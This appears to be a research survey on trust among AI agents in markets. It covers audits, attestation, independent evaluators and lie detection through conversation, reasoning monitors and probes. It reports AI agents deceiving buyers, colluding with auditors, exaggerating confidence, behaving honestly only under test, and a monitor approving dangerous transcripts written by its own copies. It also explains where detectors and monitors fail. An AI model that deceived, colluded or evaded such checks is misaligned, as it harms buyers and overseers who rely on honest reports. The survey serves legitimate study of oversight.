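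Agents could ask a much more powerful system to check their commitments, but the post warns that running one might cost more than the extra trust is worth. An intermediary could also be dishonest. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson et al., 2023) considers agents that show their parameters only to a mediator to protect their privacy. The mediator then has an incentive to take bribes and misreport the parameters, because no single agent could prove that the mediator had cheated.

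Verification may at least favour cooperation over threats. The post argues that both parties to a beneficial deal have a reason to spend resources on checking it, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to check it. It makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which need little checking. The bread seller's rule is a very simple mechanism, so a buyer may find it hard to ignore.

### Is the code on display the code in use?

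An operator could show the buyer an honest program and run a different one, or change the program after the buyer has read it. Attestation largely solves this for a single message by letting the buyer check that the code it read has the same hash as the code that produced the message.

Attestation does not cover what happens outside the enclave. An attested agent might agree to ship a good jacket while an unattested program in the warehouse picks out a leaky one. The operator might also run a second, dishonest agent under another name. Attestation is therefore most useful when the attested program controls the outcome itself. For example, an escrow program could hold the buyer's payment and release it under published rules, although it would still need a trustworthy report that the jacket had arrived.

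### Transparency can help sellers collude

Two competing sellers that could read each other's programs might use this ability to keep prices high. Each could submit a program that charges the high price if the other program will too, and a lower price otherwise. This counts as cooperation in the sellers' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it makes buyers pay more.

Duclaux and colleagues examined how much transparency such cooperation needs. They had eight simple programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, and let the programs that earned more become more common. The Bidding Arena lacked this kind of population test. When programs could identify each other exactly, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Under two alternative sets of assumptions, 97.5% and 95.9% of populations did.

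The researchers then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. In one version, the information reflected how similarly programs behave, measured by the number of opponents that two programs treat differently. When programs in this version required 80% confidence, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48.

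Programs that required less confidence needed less information. When they required 50% confidence, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 if the information was about behaviour and 0.07 if it was about code similarity. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

These are toy programs, and nobody has shown that language models have a similar threshold. If they do, a small increase in what sellers know about each other could turn a competitive market into a collusive one. Publishing code for buyers to check would also let rival sellers read it. A marketplace could limit this by keeping the code secret and using an attested model to check it, so that buyers learn only whether the code follows a particular rule.

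Duclaux and colleagues worry most about AI systems whose job is to check one another. If an auditing agent and a seller agent could read each other's code, both might do better by agreeing that the auditor will approve false claims.

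## How often must auditors check, and what makes them trustworthy?

Even an auditor who isn't colluding with the seller cannot check everything, because testing a jacket costs money and reading an agent's instructions and logs takes time. Auditors have to choose which claims to check, and how they choose affects how often sellers lie.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this problem an inspection game. Suppose a marketplace audits sellers' claims. An audit costs k = $2 and always reveals the truth. An uncaught lie costs the marketplace B = $20 in refunds and lost customers, so catching a lie saves it B. As in the earlier examples, the seller gains G = $10 from a lie that goes uncaught and loses L = $40 if it is caught. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

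| | Marketplace audits | Marketplace does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Seller lies | −40, −2 | 10, −20 |

Suppose the marketplace decides case by case whether to audit a claim. If sellers always lied, it would audit every claim and lying would lose money, but if they never lied, it would stop auditing and lying would be profitable again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, which requires each side to be indifferent between its two options.

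Let x be the probability that a claim is a lie. Skipping an audit costs the marketplace xB on average, and auditing costs k. These are equal when:

x = k/B = 2/20 = 0.10

An audit always catches a lie, so the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the audit rate, a, equals the earlier break-even detection rate, G/(G + L), or 0.20.

Cheaper audits therefore reduce lying but don't eliminate it. If the cost of an audit falls from $2 to 10 cents, the share of false claims falls from 10% to 0.5%, while the audit rate stays at 20%. Heavier penalties don't reduce lying, because the marketplace responds by checking less. Raising the penalty, L, to $190 cuts the audit rate to 5%, but 10% of claims are still false.

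Now suppose the marketplace commits in advance to auditing a random 21% of claims. A lie then loses the seller $0.50 on average (0.79 × $10 − 0.21 × $40 = −$0.50), so a seller that cares about profit stops lying.

| Cost of an audit | Lies, case by case | Marketplace's loss per claim | Lies, committed to 21% | Marketplace's loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100% | $20.00 | 0% | $12.60 |
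| $2 | 10% | $2.00 | 0% | $0.42 |
| $1 | 5% | $1.00 | 0% | $0.21 |
| $0.10 | 0.5% | $0.10 | 0% | $0.02 |

Committing to audits in advance makes even a $60 audit worthwhile. An auditor deciding case by case would never spend $60 to catch a $20 lie, so every seller would lie.

The marketplace may find it hard to keep its promise to audit, because once sellers are honest, every audit costs money and finds nothing, which gives it an incentive to skip some. It could let a public random draw or an attested program choose which claims to audit, so that sellers can see that the audits are happening. Individual buyers would find commitment harder, because each buyer pays the full cost of its audits while the deterrent also protects every other buyer.

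Real audits also make mistakes. If an audit catches a share d of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest claims, an honest seller loses afL on average, and honesty does better than lying when:

a > G / (d(G + L) − fL)

With f = 0.05, the marketplace must audit 26% of claims if audits catch 80% of lies, and 43% if they catch half. If audits catch only 20%, even checking every claim isn't enough.

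### What the game implies for an arms race

The prediction that cheap checks would switch a market to honesty assumed that the detection rate stays fixed as lies become rarer. But if auditors decide case by case whether to check, auditing stops being worthwhile when lies are rare. The detection rate then falls and some lies survive, even though no seller has learned to evade detection. A low but persistent rate of lying is therefore not evidence of an arms race between sellers and auditors.

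Cycles of lying and auditing aren't good evidence of an arms race either. If agents copy whatever worked last month, lying may rise until audits increase, then fall until audits lapse. A better sign would be a fall in d, the share of lies that an audit catches at a given level of thoroughness. If the auditor commits to an audit rate, cheaper audits can end lying, but only until sellers find lies that the audits miss.

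All this assumes that sellers respond to incentives, and AI agents may not. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although its other bids were close. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' study also largely ignored a reputation penalty until a note prompted them to think about it. An audit rate just above the threshold may therefore not deter the agents, but operators would still have a reason to replace agents whose lies lose money.

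### Rejecting claims that nobody can check

An auditor can also require the agents it audits to supply claims it can check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, paired two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposes trades and a risk manager that approves or rejects them. The trader attaches up to four claims in a fixed format, including whether the trade is a hedge or a speculation and whether its risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits a proposal with some probability and checks one to four of the claims. It rejects borderline proposals that come without checkable claims.

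About half the trades were borderline, meaning they complied with the rules but came within 8% of a limit. Without attached claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of these when it never audited and none when it always did. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff on borderline trades was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Always auditing lowered these to 1.54 and −0.07, because audits reduce the payoff even when the risk manager rejects the trade.

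Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke a limit in these runs. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits, and point to a test in which only 0.4% did, even though the trader gained 2 from an approval and lost only 1 if caught. But with those payoffs, a trader gains on average by lying unless audits catch two lies in three, and the risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so a trader that responded to incentives would have lied. Bad approvals were also below 1% when there were no audits, so something else must have kept them low. The trader may have had little inclination to lie, or the rules for accepting claims may have screened out the bad trades.

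The results on spot checks are doubtful too. Checking one random claim per audit led to about as few bad approvals as checking all four, but the one-claim audits never found a fault, while 26% of the four-claim audits did. If at least one of four claims is faulty in 26% of proposals, checking one at random should find a fault at least 6.5% of the time.

The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that good trades fail when the receiver treats unsupported proposals as bad news and honest agents have no way to supply checkable claims. It doesn't show how much the fixed format contributed, because Bańka and Chudziak never tested a trader that explained itself only in ordinary prose.

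### Making rare audits count

A larger penalty can compensate for a lower audit rate. With G = 10, the penalty must exceed 10(1 − a)/a, which is 40 at an audit rate of 20%, 190 at 5% and 990 at 1%. A small operator may be unable to pay 990, and an audit that wrongly flags an honest one could put it out of business.

Rewards similarly affect how honestly agents report their confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each offer a contribution, such as search results, and say how confident they are that it is relevant. A platform then chooses two of the contributions based on that stated confidence. Agents exaggerated when they benefited from being chosen. Their reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of agents that would otherwise have fallen short reported enough confidence to qualify.

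A common remedy is to pay each agent 1 − (r − y)², where r is its reported confidence and y is 1 if the contribution proves relevant and 0 if not. An agent that cares only about this payment does best by reporting what it believes. But exaggerating by d lowers its expected payment by only d². If being chosen is worth 1, an agent whose honest report would fall just under 0.1 short of the cutoff for being chosen can give up about 0.01 to gain 1. In the experiment, 51.6% of agents still exaggerated enough to pass the cutoff.

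Zhou and colleagues' method, audited pivot scoring, combines four payments:

- The platform takes back the benefit of being chosen.
- It charges each chosen agent for the value that the others lose because of its selection.
- It pays a chosen agent if an audit finds its contribution relevant.
- It adds the payment for accurate confidence, which also depends on an audit.

Together, these make honest reporting the best strategy on average. To allow for rare audits, the platform divides each payment that depends on an audit by the audit rate. Under full auditing, an agent due $0.80 receives $0.80 every time. At an audit rate of 10%, it receives $8 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its average pay is the same.

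But its pay becomes much less predictable. If F is the payment under full auditing and ε is the audit rate, the variance of the actual payment is:

E[F²]/ε − (E[F])²

The first term grows tenfold when the audit rate falls from 100% to 10%. In Zhou and colleagues' two tests, which covered web search and database faults, the variance of payments grew 15.4-fold and 30.1-fold. At a 10% audit rate, none of the six agents is audited in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of rounds.

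When an operator compares two agents after a few days, the difference in their earnings may therefore be mostly luck. Honesty still has the higher average payoff, but the advantage takes more sales to show, so selection favours honesty more slowly. An operator short of cash may also prefer an agent with a lower but steadier income.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method with a tool that showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make. With that help, 0.8% of agents were wrongly chosen, compared with 75.3% when agents were only paid for accurate confidence. A simpler method, which just paid for accurate confidence and took back the benefit of being chosen, lowered the rate from 75.3% to 2.1%. The study didn't test whether agents would report honestly under either method without the tool.

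The platform must also know how much each agent gains from being chosen. When its estimate was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring produced the same selection and ranking as honest reports would have in only 46.5% of cases. A marketplace would rarely know a seller's profit that precisely.

### Who audits the auditor?

The marketplace in the inspection game has an incentive to catch lies because it bears the losses they cause, but an auditor hired by the seller may lose that client by reporting a lie.

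In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors invented some of the readings.

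The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. In each region, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
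4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at the plants that hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

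The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This is unusually good evidence that honest auditing can improve the behaviour it measures, but people did the auditing and ran the plants, and AI agents may respond differently.

The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues give some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The repeat readings resemble the committed audits in the inspection game, because auditors knew the 20% rate in advance but not which readings the agency would repeat.

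An AI marketplace could copy most of this by collecting a fee from every seller, assigning auditors at random and having someone else repeat a fixed share of the auditors' tests. Sellers would then have no say in who audits them, though buyers would still have to trust the marketplace.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun giving outside evaluators more access to their systems. These evaluators assess model safety, which has little to do with sales claims, but their agreements show what a company may be willing to let an auditor see and publish.

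The terms for publishing outside test results used to be stricter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that results from outside testing before a model's release were confidential or needed its approval before publication.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of these six.

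Other evaluators get less freedom than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the clearest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of them, and others come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

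| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance, though Apollo can ask to speak to others |
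| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Response to redactions | METR can say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

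Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

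The other three have narrower tasks. METR is examining one large training run. Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

A right to redact does less harm if readers know whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where noted. A buyer agent could require a similar statement in any audit report.

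Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, both companies choose their evaluators, and neither agreement provides for a second organisation to repeat a random share of the work. Anthropic's ban on shareholdings removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still fear losing access if it is too critical.

Time is another constraint. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Using AI auditors may therefore reduce both k, the cost of an audit, and d, the share of lies it catches.

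### Tying an audit to the code in use

An audit of a seller's agent helps a buyer only if the seller is still using that agent. Allen and colleagues note that organisations are often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. Even an honest company may test one version and release another. In 2025, OpenAI told CNBC that it had run some safety tests on near-final versions of its o1 model, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*. OpenAI said the later changes were too small to require new tests.

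Attestation, in which hardware signs the hash of the program it runs, can close this gap:

1. The auditor examines the agent and computes a hash of its model weights, instructions, tools and settings.
2. The auditor signs a certificate containing the hash, the tests it ran, the results and an expiry date.
3. When the agent makes a claim, the hardware signs the claim together with the hash of the agent that produced it.
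4. The buyer checks both signatures and confirms that the hashes match.

If the operator changes anything the hash covers, the match fails. Correcting a typo breaks the match just as adding an instruction to lie would, so even a harmless update invalidates the certificate. If an audit takes two weeks and the operator updates its agent every week, the version in use will never have a valid certificate.

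Other changes alter an agent's behaviour without altering the hash.

| What changes | Does the hash change? | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or tools inside the enclave | Yes | New tests of the agent's behaviour |
| The agent's private instructions | Only if the hash covers them | A hash that includes them, and new tests |
| A model or tool on another company's server | No | An attestation from that company |
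| The agent's memory of earlier sales | Usually no | Tests with realistic memories, or a limit on what the agent stores |
| Product records and web pages the agent reads | No | A fresh check of the claims that depend on them |

Agents' instructions deserve particular attention because the measurement in Jin and colleagues' system doesn't cover them, and because agents in the Bidding Arena deceived more often after revising their instructions just once.

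A marketplace could reduce the cost of repeated audits by running standard automated tests on every new version of an agent and having a human auditor examine a random sample of versions. But operators would learn what the standard tests contain and might tune their agents to pass them.

A matching hash also can't rule out an agent that recognises tests and is honest only during them. Anthropic says evaluators need the expertise to spot this kind of problem. For a seller agent, the auditor could check a random sample of real sales, much as the agency in Gujarat made unannounced visits. If the agent can't tell which sales the auditor will check, it can't limit its lies to the others.

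## How well can an agent tell that its counterpart is lying?

Most sales will never be audited, so a buyer agent often has to judge for itself whether to believe a seller. In an ordinary sale, it can see the conversation and perhaps a record of the seller's past dealings, but not the seller's written reasoning or the internal activity of the seller's model. Many of the best published detection results come from researchers who could read one or the other.

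### Judging from the conversation

Werewolf is a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile side. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models single remarks from Chinese-language games between AI agents and asked which side each speaker was on. The models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the clearest verbal differences between the sides depended almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence"), which a liar could easily learn to avoid. The test also did not measure lie detection directly, because the models were identifying a speaker's side and hostile players often say true things.

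Agents did worse when they judged each other during play. In Agarwal, Rana and colleagues' *WOLF* (2025), they were right about 52% of statements. They flagged 60% of the werewolves' statements as deceptive, but also 61% to 62% of those by two honest roles, the Seer and the Doctor, who often have good reasons to withhold information. An honest seller that keeps its lowest price private might arouse the same suspicion. These figures are uncertain because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another, and relies on speakers to report when they were being deceptive.

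What each side stands to gain may be a better clue than wording. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Their detector works out which moves a message proposes. It then uses part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, to estimate how well each player would do, and calculates three scores:

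- **Bait** is what the recipient would gain by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if the sender keeps its word.
- **Switch** is what a recipient that follows the proposal would lose if the sender broke its word.
- **Edge** is how much better a treacherous sender would do if the recipient followed the proposal.

In the earlier jacket sale, the buyer gets 2 from an honest seller, −1 from a cheating one and 0 by walking away, so the bait is 2 and the switch is 3. A cheating seller gets 3 if the buyer goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, so the edge is also 3. These scores measure the temptation to lie, so they would be the same for an honest seller. The detector therefore feeds them into a small neural network along with the wording of the message.

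Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages between human players, who had marked 80 of them as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, so it caught only 24% of the lies. Most of the lies it missed proposed no specific moves. The one honest message it flagged came from a player who could have profited from betrayal but kept a promise. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model asked to judge the messages directly, caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 412 honest messages.

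A client that knew a developer's costs and other commitments could apply the same reasoning to the developer's promise to finish in 14 days. Sellers usually keep such facts private, whereas in Diplomacy every player can see the whole board.

### When the detector already knows the facts

A conversation can reveal much more if the detector knows the truth independently. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, described its methods in a retrospective. Its conversation-only detector used a much smaller model as a judge:

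1. The judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. It rewrites the suspect's reply as a plain list of claims.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, once with "honest" as the first option and once with "deceptive" first.

This detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.926. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a simple baseline had already reached 0.96 on one of the two test sets. On the harder set, EleutherAI raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.88.

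Some of this success comes from knowledge that the judge and the suspect share. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which the suspect gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer, although in half of them it did. Three judges still told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by assuming that the suspect knew what they knew.

A buyer agent can't check claims about private facts against what it already knows. It may know that Fiji is a country, but not whether a particular jacket leaks at the seams. When a suspect's denial was only about itself, with no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance. The bread seller's claim that it couldn't go below $2.30 was also only about itself.

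### Misleading without lying

A detector that looks for false statements may find few of them. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill their crewmates without being voted out. The agents ran on Llama 3.2, an older model. Of the statements coded as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were false. None of the reported categories is for honest remarks, so the 91.2% may include some innocent vagueness.

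Evasion increased as crews voted out more players, but it didn't reliably help impostors win. The number of discussions a crew held also didn't make much difference to its chances of winning. The study didn't measure how accurately agents identified impostors.

A buyer can respond to vagueness by asking a direct question. A seller that has praised its jacket's outer fabric would then have to admit that the seams leak, refuse to answer, or lie outright. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that researchers at the February 2026 workshop rated a version of this among the most promising tests for lie detectors. In this version, testers question the model about its suspicious behaviour and apply the detector to its answers.

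### What a record adds

A weak detector becomes more useful when a buyer can combine several of its judgements. Suppose one seller in ten is a liar, and a detector judges 65% of statements correctly, roughly the accuracy of the Werewolf judges. If it flags one statement, the chance that the seller is a liar is only 17%. If it flags five in a row, the chance rises to 71%, provided its errors are independent. They may not be, since a detector that mistakes an honest seller's style for deceit will probably do so every time.

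Cui and colleagues studied Werewolf games and found that a score based on the speaker's words separated the two sides with an AUROC of 0.56 after one turn and 0.64 after three, but the two figures cover different groups of speakers. Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to over 60% as games went on, but one of their tables lists villagers' final suspicion of werewolves as 46%.

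An agent's ability to spot a liar also depends on how it keeps track of past behaviour. In *WOLF*, each new judgement gets a weight of 70%, and all earlier judgements together get 30%. After two remarks that arouse no suspicion, only 9% of the earlier suspicion remains, so a liar could remove most of it by making small talk. The agents in Bhandary and colleagues' sustainability game saw whether their neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions. Small talk cannot improve that kind of record, but someone has to observe what each agent did.

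### Reading the seller's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning may mention a fault that the reply denies. In the used-car negotiations in *Thinking Out Loud*, the seller asked $12,600 for a car that might need a $6,000 transmission replacement within months. A very small model, Qwen3.5 2B, monitored the seller by reading each message together with the reasoning behind it. When it detected concealment, it sent the buyer an explanation before the buyer's next turn.

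When a mid-sized model negotiated to buy cars from a large one, adding a monitor increased the share of negotiations that ended without a sale from 8% to 41%. The share rose to 56% when the seller knew about the monitor, but the seller didn't become more honest. The monitor raised 109 alerts over 100 negotiations, compared with 103 when the seller was unaware of it. Many cars still sold for well above their real value.

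The weakest buyer, a 2-billion-parameter model, gained least from the warnings. When buying from the large model, it accepted a deal more often than not. Lack of information was probably not the main problem, because an alert could describe the fault itself. One described a shudder, mentioned in the seller's reasoning, that was "temporarily masked and not documented". The result is consistent with the earlier price negotiations, in which uninformed agents were mildly credulous. Even when the largest Qwen model was both buyer and seller, the buyer got a poor deal in about 13% of trials.

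The researchers checked 60 alerts from the monitor by hand and judged 50 of them, or 83%, to be correct. The monitor would probably do worse in an ordinary market, because every seller in the experiment had instructions to hide a fault, so there were no honest sellers for it to accuse falsely. The researchers didn't measure how many lies it missed.

Seeing a model's reasoning as well as its reply sometimes does little to help a judge detect lies. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a comparison from Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a judge the reasoning behind Claude models' replies in three settings. This raised the judge's AUROC by only about 0.02 on average.

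A seller would rarely let a buyer read its agent's reasoning, because the reasoning might reveal the seller's lowest price. A monitor that both sides accept, running inside attested hardware, could read the reasoning and report only a verdict, but the seller's agent might still learn not to mention a product's faults in its written reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe looks for a pattern in those numbers that separates lies from honest statements. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, include a particularly simple kind, which works like this:

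1. Record the model's numbers for many statements already labelled as honest or deceptive.
2. Calculate the average list for each group.
3. Subtract the honest average from the deceptive average, which gives a weight for each position in the list.
4. Multiply a new statement's numbers by these weights and add up the results. A total above some threshold counts as a lie.

Suppose there are only two numbers, and they average (1, 2) for honest statements and (3, 1) for lies. The weights are then 2 and −1. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new statement with the numbers (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe flags it as a lie.

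Probes can work well on the kinds of deception they were built to detect. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports a best accuracy of more than 90%, although its probes did no better than chance on the smallest models. Unfamiliar lies are much harder to detect. Moustafa and colleagues trained a standard probe on one collection of deceptive statements, tested it on four other kinds, and compared it with a probe trained on the kind of lie being tested.

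| Kind of lie | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probes in the last column also used a follow-up question asking the model whether it had been deceptive, but this doesn't explain the gap, because probes that used the same question but were trained on other lies averaged only 0.41.

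Other researchers also found that deception probes become unreliable when conditions change. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests as profoundly fragile under changed conditions. All five probes that EleutherAI tested after the competition gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. In the competition itself, access to the models' internals had raised EleutherAI's score only from 0.926 to 0.945, and its method still relied mostly on reading the conversation.

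One remedy is to use a different probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results, but a buyer would have to guess in advance how a seller might deceive it.

### Asking the model about its own lies

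Wang and colleagues compared probes with simpler methods in five settings. In one, Claude gave wrong answers to people who seemed to intend harm. In others, the researchers had trained models to deny following a secret instruction or to hide a goal. The detectors had to work without labelled examples of these lies, because anyone who could label them would have little need for a detector.

When a model was shown its own statements in a separate conversation and asked whether they were false, its answers had an average AUROC of 0.82. First training the model on general examples of honesty and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised this to 0.88. Probes did worse. One set-up that scored 0.96 in earlier work on a different model scored 0.70 on Claude Haiku 3.5, or 0.82 after adjustments, and it generalised poorly to the model with a hidden goal.

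These results suggest that a model trained to tell a lie may not defend it in every context. But a buyer can't question the seller's model in private unless the seller allows it. The buyer could rent the same commercial model, but that copy wouldn't have the seller's instructions or product records.

A detector may work without access to the suspect's own model. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents' work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to that model's internal activity. The probe's AUROC for false statements was 0.979. However, at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. At the 2% rate, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

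### When one accusation in three is wrong

Suppose 10% of sellers' statements are lies, and a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. Out of 1,000 statements, it catches 90 of the 100 lies but also flags 45 of the 900 honest ones. That makes 135 accusations, and 45 of them, or one in three, are wrong. The share depends on how common lies are:

| Share of statements that are lies | Lies caught per 1,000 statements | Honest statements flagged | Accusations that are wrong |
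|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

As lies become rarer in a market, a larger share of a detector's accusations are false, and accusations from less accurate detectors become unreliable sooner. EleutherAI's conversation-only detector averaged 83% accuracy when lies and honest statements were weighted equally. If it were equally accurate on both, about 65% of its accusations would be wrong in a market where 10% of statements were lies.

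A detector can deter lying even when many of its accusations are wrong. With the earlier figures of G = 10, L = 40, f = 0.05 and c = 1, honesty is the better choice once the detection rate exceeds 0.26, and this detector's rate is 0.90. But false accusations cost honest sellers an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 per statement, and an honest seller whose listing contains 20 claims has a 64% chance of at least one false accusation if the errors are independent.

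Lowering the price after an accusation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a used car is worth $12,000 if it is sound and $6,000 if it has a hidden fault, and one in ten sellers who call their car sound is lying. Two in three accusations are right, so an accused seller's car is worth $8,000 on average. But if the buyer offers $8,000, only the liars will accept, because a wrongly accused seller's car is worth $12,000. The buyer therefore gets only faulty cars and overpays by $2,000 for each.

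An agent would do better to ask for proof when the detector flags its counterpart. If buyers had a mechanic inspect only the cars whose sellers the detector flagged, they would find 90% of the faulty ones while inspecting 13.5% of all cars. Honest sellers who were flagged could clear themselves, although someone would have to pay for the inspection.

### What strangers who deal once would need

Two agents that meet only once have no shared history, and neither is likely to give the other access to its model's internals. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues for such access in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) because a model that always denies a secret goal may leave no evidence in what it writes. Its researchers also built a monitor that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but approved dangerous ones written by copies of itself. A marketplace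 that runs a lie detector for both sides should therefore not base it on the same model as the seller's agent.

Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers one possible definition for bargaining. It counts direct claims that contradict facts the speaker privately knows, such as an invented rival buyer, a false deadline or the denial of a known defect. A seller that kept quiet about the defect would not be lying under this definition.

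Agreeing on how well a detector works may be harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack test examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Nearly all participants in the FAR.AI workshop agreed that researchers must explain how they know when a model is lying, and most wanted tests on unfamiliar data. They were divided over whether a study must state its intended balance between false alarms and missed lies. Seven considered this essential, five desirable and two neither. The false alarm rate may matter most to an honest seller, who could be fined if wrongly flagged as lying.

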